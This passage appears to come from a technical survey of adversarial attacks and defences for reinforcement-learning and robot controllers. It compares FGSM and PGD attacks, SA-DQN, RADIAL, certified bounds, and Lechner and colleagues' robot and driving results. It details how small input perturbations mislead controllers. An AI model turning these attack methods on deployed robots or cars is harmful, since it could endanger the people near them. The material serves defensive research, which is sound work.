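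Kos and Song then continued training the controller with an FGSM perturbation on every frame. It recovered, and afterwards withstood FGSM at radii smaller and larger than the one used in retraining. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that other attacks might still work. They also mapped which actions the controller chose in the neighborhood of a single frame, and the map looked even more fragmented after retraining than before. Retraining may have moved the harmful regions to where FGSM does not reach them, without removing them.

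Zhang and colleagues report that Behzadan and Munir's adversarial training of DQNs raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, so the controller still lost. Zhang and colleagues trained DQNs in the same way, with attacks on half of the frames, and tested them with ten-step PGD at a radius of 1/255. The Pong score under attack was again −21, and the score without an attack fell from 21 to 10.1. On RoadRunner, the controller scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 under attack.

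Several features of Q-learning probably contribute to this failure. The loss measures the error in one action's value, but an attack exploits the difference between two values. Suppose the network rates "up" at 0.80 and "down" at 0.78 in a Pong frame. A perturbation that lowers the first value by 0.03 reverses the choice, yet it adds only 0.03² = 0.0009 to the loss. Such small gaps are common in Pong because one paddle movement rarely decides a point. Each recorded step also corrects only the value of the action the controller took.

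Stored perturbations also go out of date, because the algorithm computed them against an earlier version of the network. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) later cut the buffer from 200,000 steps to 50,000 for this reason.

### A penalty on changing the preferred action

SA-DQN is the DQN version of the smoothing penalty that Zhang and colleagues developed for walking robots. A DQN always takes its top-rated action, so the total variation distance between its choices on two frames is either 0 or 1, and training cannot reduce it gradually. SA-DQN therefore penalises the values themselves. For each frame s it adds

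max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c )

Here a\* is the preferred action on the true frame and c is a small positive constant. The penalty falls until the value of a\* exceeds that of every other action by at least c on every frame within the radius. It then stays constant, so it does not push the values further apart. Training can estimate the inner maximum with PGD or bound it with convex relaxation.

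The table gives clean scores, then scores under ten-step PGD at 1/255, as Zhang and colleagues measured them.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| Half of the frames attacked | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, convex | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

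On Freeway, training with convex relaxation lowered the score by four crossings without an attack, and an attack with 50 PGD steps did not lower it further.

Convex relaxation can also prove that no perturbation within the radius changes a given action. The proof succeeded for every action in the tested games of Pong and Freeway, for 98% of actions in BankHeist and for 48% in RoadRunner. The score of 21 in those Pong games is therefore guaranteed against any attacker limited to 1/255. For the networks trained with PGD, the proof failed for every action in every game, although the Pong network also scored 21 under attack.

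### Interval bounds on the values

SA-DQN treats every change of action as equally bad, even if the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weighted the changes by what they cost. Their method, RADIAL, uses interval bound propagation to find a lowest and a highest possible value for each action. If a is the action taken and D(y) is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or zero if it does not, the adversarial part of the loss is the sum over the other actions y of

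D(y) · max(0, highest Q of y − lowest Q of a + D(y)/2)

Suppose the action taken has a value of 10 and an interval from 9 to 11. A second action, with a value of 9.8 and an interval from 8.8 to 10.8, overlaps it heavily, but choosing it by mistake would lose only 0.2 in value. It therefore adds just 0.2 × (10.8 − 9 + 0.1) = 0.38 to the loss. A third action, with a value of 4 and an interval from 0 to 8, does not overlap the first, but it still adds 6 × (8 − 9 + 3) = 12 because the loss includes a safety margin of half the difference in value.

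The full loss is a weighted average of this sum and the ordinary DQN loss. Interval bounds are quick to compute. Training took 17 hours, including the initial standard training, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained at 1/255 and tested with ten-step PGD up to five times that radius.

| Game | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
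| Pong | Plain DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Plain DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | Plain DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
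| RoadRunner | Plain DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

By these figures, RADIAL loses almost no performance when there is no attack, and it remains robust well beyond the training radius. But the Freeway score rises slightly under attack, which suggests that the attack is weak. This version of PGD only pushes the network away from its preferred action, and the action it takes instead may be just as good or better.

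### The same networks under stronger attacks

Wu and Vorobeychik tested the defended networks again. They ran four attacks and reported the lowest score:

- PGD with 30 steps instead of ten.
- One FGSM step from a random starting point.
- The same step from up to 1,000 random starting points, stopping at the first altered frame that changes the action.
- The same step from 1,000 starting points, keeping the altered frame that leads to the action with the lowest value.

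At an attack strength of 5/255, RADIAL's score dropped from 21 to −17.7 on Pong, from 1,183 to 582 on BankHeist and from 23,820 to 7,195 on RoadRunner. SA-DQN's RoadRunner score dropped from 3,350 to 985. On Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, the 30-step PGD attack alone was enough to make RADIAL lose heavily. The clean scores match the published ones almost exactly, so the tested networks were very probably the published ones.

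The attacks with many random starts did the most damage to networks with misleading gradients. Wu and Vorobeychik repeatedly got such networks when they trained on interval bounds at larger radii. One of these, a Pong network, had gradients close to zero almost everywhere. All four attacks treat each frame separately, so a learned adversary might lower the scores further.

### Raising the radius in stages

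Training directly at a large radius fails for DQNs much as it does for walkers. The simplest remedy is a curriculum that starts with a small radius and raises it step by step, but Wu and Vorobeychik found that this alone worked poorly. One unlucky training run spoils every later stage. They therefore repeated the runs and selected among the results:

1. Start from a network that is already robust at a small radius, usually a RADIAL network that holds up to 3/255.
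2. Train several copies of it for 4.5 million frames each while the radius rises by 1/255.
3. Keep the copy with the highest sum of its clean score and the average of its attacked scores at the new and the previous radius.
4. Test this copy at larger radii, skip those at which it already scores well enough, and repeat from step 2.

A cautious variant never skips a radius. Step 3 takes the clean score into account because networks that play well without an attack were more stable in later stages.

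The attack used in training also differs from ordinary PGD. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

Σₐ softmax(Q(s + δ))ₐ · Q′(s, a)

The softmax turns the values on the altered frame into approximate probabilities of choosing each action. Q′, the second copy of the network that DQN training keeps for computing targets, estimates the values of those actions on the true frame. The attack therefore pushes the controller towards bad actions, not just different ones. A single FGSM step from a random start approximates the minimum, and the altered frame then replaces the interval bound in a RADIAL-type loss.

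Each score below is again the lowest under the four attacks. "One run" means a curriculum with a single run per stage, and "best run" means one that selects among several runs per stage.

| Game | Training | Clean | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Plain DQN | 1,326 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 582 | 0 | 0 |
| | Attacked frames, single radius | 1,271 | 129 | 6 | 0 |
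| | Attacked frames, one run | 1,311 | 245 | 1 | 0 |
| | Attacked frames, best run | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 |
| | Attacked frames, best run, skipping | 1,308 | 1,096 | 664 | 587 |
| | Interval bounds, best run | 1,226 | 1,226 | 1,224 | 229 |
| | Interval bounds, then attacked frames | 1,215 | 1,093 | 1,011 | 962 |
| RoadRunner | Plain DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 985 | 0 | 0 |
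| | RADIAL | 44,595 | 7,195 | 495 | 0 |
| | Attacked frames, single radius | 39,890 | 20,160 | 0 | 0 |
| | Attacked frames, one run | 47,925 | 37,745 | 10 | 0 |
| | Attacked frames, best run | 45,815 | 31,305 | 11,405 | 6,335 |

Selecting among runs accounts for most of the improvement on BankHeist. On RoadRunner it helps only at attack strengths of 10/255 and above, and a single run per stage does better at 5/255. In Pong, the cautious curriculum on attacked frames kept a perfect score of 21 at 25/255, while the curriculum on interval bounds had already dropped to −20.9 at 20/255.

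Part of this gain comes from extra training. On Pong, the cautious curriculum needed 66 rounds of 4.5 million frames each, or about 300 million frames, while RADIAL needed one round. Skipping cut this to about 19 rounds, with results as good or better in most games.

Li, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAR-DQN, claim that robust play need not reduce clean performance if the set of actions is finite and no false reading changes which action is optimal. Atari games satisfy the first condition. The second is plausible for small radii, since a slight change in brightness rarely makes one game situation look like another. The Pong scores fit the claim, at 21 points both without an attack and at 25/255. On BankHeist, the network that is most robust at 15/255 scores 8% less than the plain DQN when neither is attacked, and its own score falls by another 21% under attack. Imperfect training could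 explain that loss, as could situations in which the second condition fails.

### Beyond the trained radius and the trained norm

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL with PPO on Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates the levels. They trained on 200 levels and tested on new ones. In FruitBot, robustness carried over to the new levels, where RADIAL scored 26.1 without an attack and 25.8 under PGD at 5/255. Plain PPO fell from 26.1 to 8.5 under the same attack. In Jumper, however, RADIAL lowered the clean score on the training levels from 8.7 to 6.6.

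Wu and Vorobeychik found that RADIAL made PPO controllers more robust than plain PPO at small radii but less robust at larger ones. When they used their own training method in FruitBot, the one-step attack eventually stopped finding harmful frames, although 30-step PGD still found them. Further training then made the controller less robust.

A robust score can be misleading, as in CoinRun, a third Procgen game. RADIAL scored 7.1 without an attack and 7.3 under an attack of radius 5/255, while plain PPO fell from 8.3 to 3.3. But Wu and Vorobeychik found that always taking one fixed action earns about as much as RADIAL at any radius. Such a controller ignores its input, so an attack on the pixels has no effect, as with the one-parameter controller whose gain drops to zero.

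Ordinary changes to the picture are larger than the perturbations used in training. Making the screen 10% brighter raises a pixel value of 200 out of 255 by 20, twenty times a training radius of 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues regard changes in brightness and contrast as more realistic for controllers that use cameras, and leave defences against them to future work.

### Guaranteed scores

When a method cannot certify every action, a guarantee on the score must cover every game that could result. In principle, interval bounds give the set of actions that an attacker might cause on each frame, and a search through all sequences of these actions finds the lowest score. If the game and the controller are deterministic, that score is a certified lower bound. But two possible actions on each of 80 frames give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues could run the full search only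 up to the first reward in Freeway.

Greedy worst-case reward is a shortcut that estimates the worst case by following a single path, always taking the possible action with the lowest value. The estimate is not guaranteed to match the true worst case, because a slightly better action now may lead to a worse position later. In the Freeway test, the estimate was too high in three of 40 episodes at some radii.

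At 1/255, the estimate for RADIAL on BankHeist is 1,345, close to its score of 1,350 under attack. For SA-DQN on RoadRunner, the estimate is 0, although the network scored 44,300 under PGD. The full search cannot find a higher score than the estimate, so the guarantee from interval bounds is also 0, and the true worst case could be anywhere between 0 and 44,300.

Other methods obtain guarantees by smoothing the controller with random noise. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review several of them. CROP, a method from 2022, averages the Q-values over many copies of the frame with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Because of this averaging, the smoothed values change only gradually with the frame. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest smoothed values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the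 preferred action cannot change while the Euclidean length of the perturbation stays below

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the return, CROP either computes a statistical lower bound from many noisy episodes or searches through the possible changes of action, which gives a tighter bound.

With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, the certified length is 0.015. On a frame of 42 by 42 pixels, the size that Kos and Song used, changing every pixel by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 42/255 = 0.165, which is eleven times the length that the guarantee covers.

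Li, Panda and Xiang use a different method to certify the whole return. They sample episodes of the smoothed controller without an attacker and bound how far an attack could shift the distribution of episodes. If the attack has Euclidean length d, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. They then use convex optimisation to find the lowest average return of any distribution within this distance, and correct for sampling error so that the bound holds with 99% confidence. The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. An earlier proof by Kumar and colleagues supports this assumption for an attacker with one budget for the whole episode, because it reduces any such attack to one that uses the whole budget on the first observation.

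Li, Panda and Xiang experimented with a simulated moon landing, a pole balanced on a cart and a machine that wears out, all with far fewer inputs than a video game. They trained controllers to avoid risk to different degrees, by penalising variation in the return as well as a low average. Moderate caution raised the certified bounds, but too much lowered them. In the machine task, this is because a cautious controller repairs the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear rarely changes the decision, but a controller that repairs it far too early wastes money whether or not anyone attacks. They did not attack their controllers, so they have no scores under attack that would show how loose the bounds are.

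Their formula allows a rough calculation for a game with images. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 42-by-42 frame by 1/255 for 1,000 frames, the total length of the change is 0.165 × √1,000 = 5.2. Keeping the total variation distance below 0.1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 21 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would hide the game image from the controller.

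## A person-following robot and a simulated car

The walkers and game-playing controllers learned from rewards inside a simulator. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner and colleagues trained controllers on recorded examples and tested them on a physical robot. They concluded that ordinary training produces better robot controllers than adversarial training. In a follow-up, they tested 456 networks, including some that steer a simulated car, and reached much the same conclusion.

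The robot has four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions. A person switches the robot on with a gesture, and it follows that person from about one metre away until another gesture switches it off. Two networks control the robot, and no other software corrects their mistakes. The gesture network, a standard image classifier called ResNet50, sorts each camera image into "idle", "enable" or "disable". While the robot is on, the follow network turns each LiDAR scan into one of seven commands: stay, or move forwards or backwards, either straight, left or right.

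### Misread gestures

Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network on 1,825 images, using FGSM with a radius ε of 0 (ordinary training), 1 or 2 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. They then tested the robot without any attack in seven scenarios, including one with the operator in a surgical mask and one with the camera facing direct sunlight. They counted only the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off against the operator's wishes.

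| Training radius | Accuracy under attack (training images) | Clean accuracy (validation images) | Errors on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

Training at radius 1 lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points but caused no additional errors on the robot. However, with so few errors, a real difference could go undetected. If errors occur independently, a count of 2 is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.2 to 7 per test. The rise to 18 errors at radius 2 is too large to be due to chance.

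The network trained at radius 2 was not robust either. Under attack it classified 32.5% of its training images correctly, while a network that always output "idle" would have reached about 45%. One likely cause is that Lechner and colleagues trained only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting. The earlier layers had learned from ordinary photographs and still passed on the attacker's changes. The 18 errors therefore came from training that failed to make the network robust, and training that succeeded might lead to more or fewer errors.

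### Certified to stop for an obstacle

A mistake by the follow network can drive the robot into a person. To rule this out, Lechner and colleagues developed safety-domain training, which protects whole regions of inputs chosen by the designer. It minimises

mean over i of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · mean over j of [ max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x)) ]

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the recorded examples. In the right-hand term, Dⱼ is a protected region, zⱼ is the correct output everywhere in it, and λ sets the weight of the worst case. Dropping the left-hand term and making every region the ε-neighbourhood of a training input gives ordinary adversarial training.

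For the robot, the regions are 240 boxes of LiDAR scans, one for each of the central rays, in which something stands directly ahead. Any command except the three forward ones counts as correct. Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit on the loss in each box, and training continues until the highest limit falls below a threshold δ. With a suitable threshold, the trained network provably never chooses a forward command for any scan in the boxes. Lechner and colleagues defined three levels of strictness.

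| Level | Rays at 20 cm or less | Range of the other rays | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | – | – | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | three neighbouring rays | 0 to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | one ray | 0 to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | one ray | 0 to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At level 1 the robot failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway. At level 2 it also failed to pass through a gate, and at level 3 it could not even follow a person across open floor. The network with ordinary training completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it choose "forward" when a large object was 10 centimetres in front of the robot. The certified networks are immune to that attack.

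Levels 2 and 3 define an obstacle in the same way. Level 3 only lets the other 540 rays read up to 4 metres instead of 3, yet the number of completed scenarios fell from four to none. Interval bounds become looser as the box grows, so the method of proof probably accounts for much of this loss. One line of ordinary code could enforce the rule by blocking forward commands whenever a central ray reads 20 centimetres or less. This would satisfy all three levels and leave the network's behaviour unchanged in every other situation. Lechner and colleagues did not test such a filter, so their results show how much performance is lost by building the rule into the network, which may be far more than is lost by obeying it.

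### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

The same number of mistakes can be harmless or disastrous depending on where they fall. Lechner and colleagues therefore define three kinds of error, using a threshold η above which a loss counts as a mistake:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above η, while every other input within a small distance has a loss below η.
- A systematic error is a loss above η on every input.
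- A conditional error is a region of inputs where the average loss is above η, while the average over all other inputs is below η.

Suppose a network steers a car by predicting the road's curvature, and nothing corrects its mistakes for 50 metres. The prediction is wrong by 0.01 per metre for one camera frame, during which the car travels a third of a metre. This transient error turns the car by 0.2 degrees and puts it 17 centimetres off course after 50 metres. A systematic error one tenth as large, lasting the whole distance, puts the car 1.25 metres off course.

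Lechner and colleagues classify the gesture network's mistakes as transient because they occurred in all seven scenarios. They classify the follow network's mistakes as conditional because each stricter level failed wherever a milder one had failed, and because levels 1 and 2 failed only while the robot was moving forwards, close to the edge of the protected boxes.

The evidence for both labels is weak. The gesture errors at radius 2 ranged from one to five per scenario, but the tests did not establish whether the network classified neighbouring images correctly, which the definition of a transient error requires. A follow network that was slightly worse everywhere would also fail the hardest scenarios first. The restriction to forward movement is better evidence for a conditional error, although following a person mostly involves moving forwards.

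### What the theorem compares

Lechner and colleagues also offer a proof that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. Their Theorem 1 concerns a network after such training, and D stands for all the protected regions together:

average loss for inputs inside D ≤ average loss for inputs outside D

The argument has three steps:

1. Training stops only when the worst loss in every region is at most δ, so the average loss inside D is at most δ.
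2. By assumption, the training loss is at least δ, and the average loss on new data is at least as high as the training loss.
3. The average over all new data mixes the inputs inside and outside D. Since the inside average is at most δ and the overall average is at least δ, the outside average must also be at least δ.

The theorem states the assumption in step 2 for the total loss, including the worst-case term, but the proof needs it for the ordinary loss alone.

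The inequality compares one network's loss on two groups of inputs. It does not compare that network with an ordinarily trained one, so it cannot show that safety-domain training does harm. Suppose δ = 0.05 and ordinary training gives an average loss of 0.30 inside D and 0.10 outside. A safety-trained network with losses of 0.04 inside and 0.08 outside satisfies the theorem and is better than the ordinary network in both places. The theorem also holds if the safety-trained network's losses are 0.04 inside and 0.25 outside, which is much worse than ordinary training outside D.

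A further argument does compare the two kinds of training. It is meant to show that any input on which safety-domain training has raised the loss lies outside the protected regions but within some distance K of one. (The published inequality is reversed, but the argument only works with a distance below K.) The argument also assumes that distant training examples do not influence the loss on an input and that retraining a network gives roughly the same losses. The first assumption is doubtful because every example changes the same parameters. The argument takes the increase in loss as given and addresses only where it occurs. Theorem 1 does not establish even that the increase occurs outside the regions, since a loss inside one could rise from 0.01 to 0.04 and stay below δ.

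Lechner and colleagues point out that transient and systematic errors are special cases of conditional errors, and infer that adversarial training can cause them too. But a method that tends to cause conditional errors need not cause every special case of them. The claim that robust training harms robots therefore depends on the experiments, and in 2021 there was one published result for each training setting.

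### Driving through four seasons

The follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, is a much larger experiment. Lechner and colleagues asked whether newer techniques from image classification had removed the tradeoff. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and adversarial weight perturbation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others.

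In the driving task, the network receives a camera image of 160 by 48 pixels and predicts the curvature of the road ahead. A human driver recorded the training data on a test track in summer and winter. The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters. The variants included an enlarged version with 7.7 million parameters and a vision transformer with 2 million.

Lechner and colleagues trained each variant at every radius from 0 to 8 colour steps, using iterative FGSM (I-FGSM). This attack divides the radius into several equal steps and computes a new gradient at each one, much like PGD without the random start. Each trained network then steered a car in VISTA, a simulator built on recorded drives. It drove 400 runs, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. The summer and winter recordings were separate from the training data, which included no autumn or night driving.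 A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

In summer and winter, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs without a crash. The enlarged network and the transformer tolerated training at large radii best, but no network drove safely at the largest radii. Stronger weight decay helped only at small radii, and the smoother activation function made driving worse. In the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn, adversarial training did more harm, and no adversarially trained network drove reliably. Ordinary training gave the best results across all four conditions.

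These runs included no attacks, so they measure the performance lost through adversarial training but not the robustness to attacks gained. Performance also dropped when the scenery changed, where a designer might have expected robust training to help.

### Larger networks and perturbed parameters

Lechner and colleagues also repeated the gesture experiment, training every layer and using five random seeds per setting. They took 459 new photographs to measure clean accuracy under conditions closer to real use. They measured robust accuracy on the original validation images, using I-FGSM at a radius of 8. Because the two accuracies are measured on different images, robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy.

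One of the techniques, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the network's parameters as well as its inputs. At each training step, the algorithm finds adversarial images, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss further, and computes the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change a little, which helps robustness carry over to new images.

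Each cell gives robust accuracy, then clean accuracy, in per cent. The column headings are training radii.

| Network (parameters) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4, AWP | 8, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million) | 2.3 / 93.5 | 18.9 / 86.1 | 55.3 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 68.6 | 60.7 / 51.8 | 75.0 / 67.7 | 47.6 / 41.4 |
| ResNet101 (43 million) | 3.8 / 85.9 | 20.7 / 82.9 | 54.8 / 76.1 | 44.4 / 41.5 | 43.9 / 41.7 | 43.8 / 41.7 | 44.2 / 41.7 |
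| ResNet152 (58 million) | 4.4 / 87.2 | 29.6 / 82.1 | 66.7 / 75.8 | 52.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 41.7 | 78.0 / 67.3 | 44.2 / 41.7 |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | 0.8 / 94.1 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 48.0 / 83.3 | 72.3 / 75.2 | 43.9 / 41.1 | 58.3 / 85.5 | 61.4 / 66.6 |
| ViT-Base (86 million) | 11.7 / 82.3 | 37.9 / 79.4 | 61.4 / 84.5 | 67.1 / 76.0 | 48.0 / 54.6 | 59.0 / 84.6 | 76.0 / 80.0 |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | 20.8 / 85.9 | 35.3 / 89.9 | 67.1 / 89.6 | 77.4 / 71.0 | 58.0 / 47.2 | 73.9 / 86.3 | 89.7 / 88.9 |

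Training ResNet50 at a radius of 4 raises its robust accuracy from 2.3% to 77.0% and lowers its clean accuracy from 93.5% to 68.6%, which is the usual trade-off. The gain in robustness overturns Lechner and colleagues' 2021 conclusion that the methods of the time could not give a robot's image classifier more than trivial robustness.

Without AWP, all six networks are most robust when trained at a radius of 2 or 4, even though the test attack has a radius of 8. Training at larger radii makes them less robust. When trained at 8, several score about 44% under attack and 41.7% without one. These figures are close to the shares of "idle" images in the two datasets, 45% and 41%, so these networks have probably learned to output "idle" for every image.

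AWP prevents this collapse in some networks. At a radius of 8, it improves all three transformers but none of the ResNets. The gain under attack increases with the size of the transformer. ViT-Large rises from 58.0% to 89.7% under attack and from 47.2% to 88.9% without an attack. At a radius of 4, AWP prevents the collapse of ResNet152, but it does not help ResNet101 and slightly lowers both scores of ResNet50.

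A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke suggests why network size might matter. About n parameters are enough to fit n training examples of d numbers each, but a network that also varies smoothly between the examples needs about n × d. For 1,825 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, that is about 359 million parameters, and ViT-Large comes closest to this number. By the same count, the largest driving network, whose images have 23,040 values each, could fit only 334 images smoothly.

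The follow network is a good test of this explanation because its inputs are small. With 2,705 scans of 541 distances each, n × d is about 1.5 million. Lechner and colleagues widened the network in stages from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters, well past that number, but accuracy at safety level 2 rose only from 76.3% to 78.5%. So having enough parameters does not by itself prevent the loss of accuracy, at least when training uses interval bounds.

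### Weighing the verdict

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Elsewhere they write that the newer techniques improve results by single digits and that the damage from adversarial training is ten times larger than these improvements. Neither version fits all of their data. For the follow network, certified training loses 6 to 8 points at levels 1 and 2, and extra width recovers about 2 of them, so the loss is three or four times the improvement. At level 3 the loss is more than 30 points, and a factor of ten is fair.

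For gestures, the best network's results contradict the verdict. ViT-Large trained with AWP at a radius of 8 has a clean accuracy of 88.9%, 5.2 points below the best clean result in the table, from an ordinarily trained ViT-Small. Under attack, it scores 89.7% and ViT-Small scores 0.8%, so the gain in accuracy under attack is 17 times the loss in clean accuracy. The AWP network's clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of an ordinarily trained ViT-Large, although the difference is within the spread between seeds.

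The break-even rule used for the walking robots gives the share of images that must be under attack before adversarial training has the better average accuracy. That share is about 5.5% for ViT-Large with AWP compared with ViT-Small with ordinary training, and 25% for ResNet50 trained at a radius of 4 compared with its ordinary version. These figures are rough because the two accuracies come from different images. A robot in a private house may never face an attacker, and ordinary training would then be the right choice even where the threshold is only 5.5%.

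The 89.7% calls for caution because the training attack and the test attack are both I-FGSM. A high score could mean that the network is robust, or only that it has become hard to attack with that method. AutoAttack often found ten-point overestimates among defended image classifiers. An overestimate of that size here would raise the break-even share only from 5.5% to 6.2%, but misleading gradients can hide much larger weaknesses. *UniAda* (2026) gives an example from driving, in which its strongest attack changed one network's steering angle by 29.2 degrees on average and FGSM changed it by only about one degree. I-FGSM is stronger than FGSM but uses the same kind of step.

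The other reason is that ViT-Large never controlled the robot. Lechner and colleagues infer from the 2021 tests that a gesture network needs more than 90% validation accuracy, which would narrowly exclude ViT-Large at 88.9%. But those tests covered only three networks. The robot worked acceptably at 92.8% and badly at 71.9%, so the requirement could lie anywhere between those figures. ViT-Large's accuracy was also measured on the new images, which seem to be harder.

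The conclusion is better supported for the car, where networks trained at large radii left the road even without an attacker. However, Lechner and colleagues used AWP only on the small convolutional network. They trained the driving transformer without it, although a transformer with AWP worked best on gestures.

### Later driving controllers

Later results for controllers that drive from camera images are mixed. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied UniAD and VAD, two large networks that turn a car's camera images into a planned path. (This is a different Zhang from those who worked on TRADES and SA-PPO.) Inside each network, successive modules detect vehicles, map the road, predict movements and plan. The team's method, MA²T, adds perturbations to the images and between the modules, and adjusts the weight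 of each module's loss.

The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. Lower is better.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Ordinary | 1.08 | 2.18 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| | PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| | MA²T | 1.28 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
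| | PGD adversarial training | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| | MA²T | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

PGD adversarial training made VAD worse in every column of the results table, which supports Lechner and colleagues' conclusion. It improved UniAD's performance under attack but considerably worsened its performance without attacks. When the attack is AutoAttack, MA²T lowers average error only if attacks occur more than 21% of the time for UniAD and more than 76% of the time for VAD. As with the gesture networks, robustness peaked at a medium training radius and declined beyond it.

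After MA²T, VAD's error is lower under FGSM and PGD than without an attack, so those attacks evidently did not target the planned path well. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that targets the planning error directly and can alter the signals between modules. MA²T reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 58%, but the remaining error was about 2.5 metres, which is more than enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

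They also let the networks drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. An attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6, and MA²T brought it back to 35.4 according to their table, or 26.9 according to their text. They give no score for the defended networks without an attack, so it is unknown how much the defence worsens normal driving. On images with artificial snow, frost or noise, MA²T reduced the planning error by 0.15 metres on average. This may differ from the poor results in autumn and at night because artificial snow covers a familiar scene, while a new season changes the scene itself.

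*DRIVE* (2024) reports that a network trained with PGD examples predicted driving commands better than its baseline even on clean images. But it had also trained for 40 more epochs (passes through the data), which may explain some of the improvement.

The clearest evidence against the verdict comes from controllers with few inputs. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulate a left turn across oncoming traffic. The controller receives the car's speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and sets the car's acceleration. It is trained by reinforcement learning against a learned adversary. Like PA-AD, this adversary chooses a harmful action and then searches for the false reading that causes it. But it is rewarded only for collisions, not for making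 the car slow or uncomfortable.

Both controllers, IGCARL and CARRL, also train under a limit on how far a false reading may change the action, much like the smoothing penalty for the walking robots. In the 2026 study, the attacker may falsify readings at no more than five of the 30 steps in an episode. CARRL stores attacked and clean steps separately and trains on equal numbers of each. Both teams compared their controllers with DARRL, an earlier adversarially trained controller.

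| Study | Controller | Clean success | Success at ε = 0.03 | Success at ε = 0.05 | Clean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | SAC, ordinary training | 100% | 35.4% | 6.5% | 13.1 m/s |
| | DARRL | 98.5% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 12.8 m/s |
| | IGCARL | 100% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 12.6 m/s |
| Wei and colleagues | PPO, ordinary training | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 13.0 m/s |
| | DARRL | 81.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 12.7 m/s |
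| | CARRL | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 11.0 m/s |

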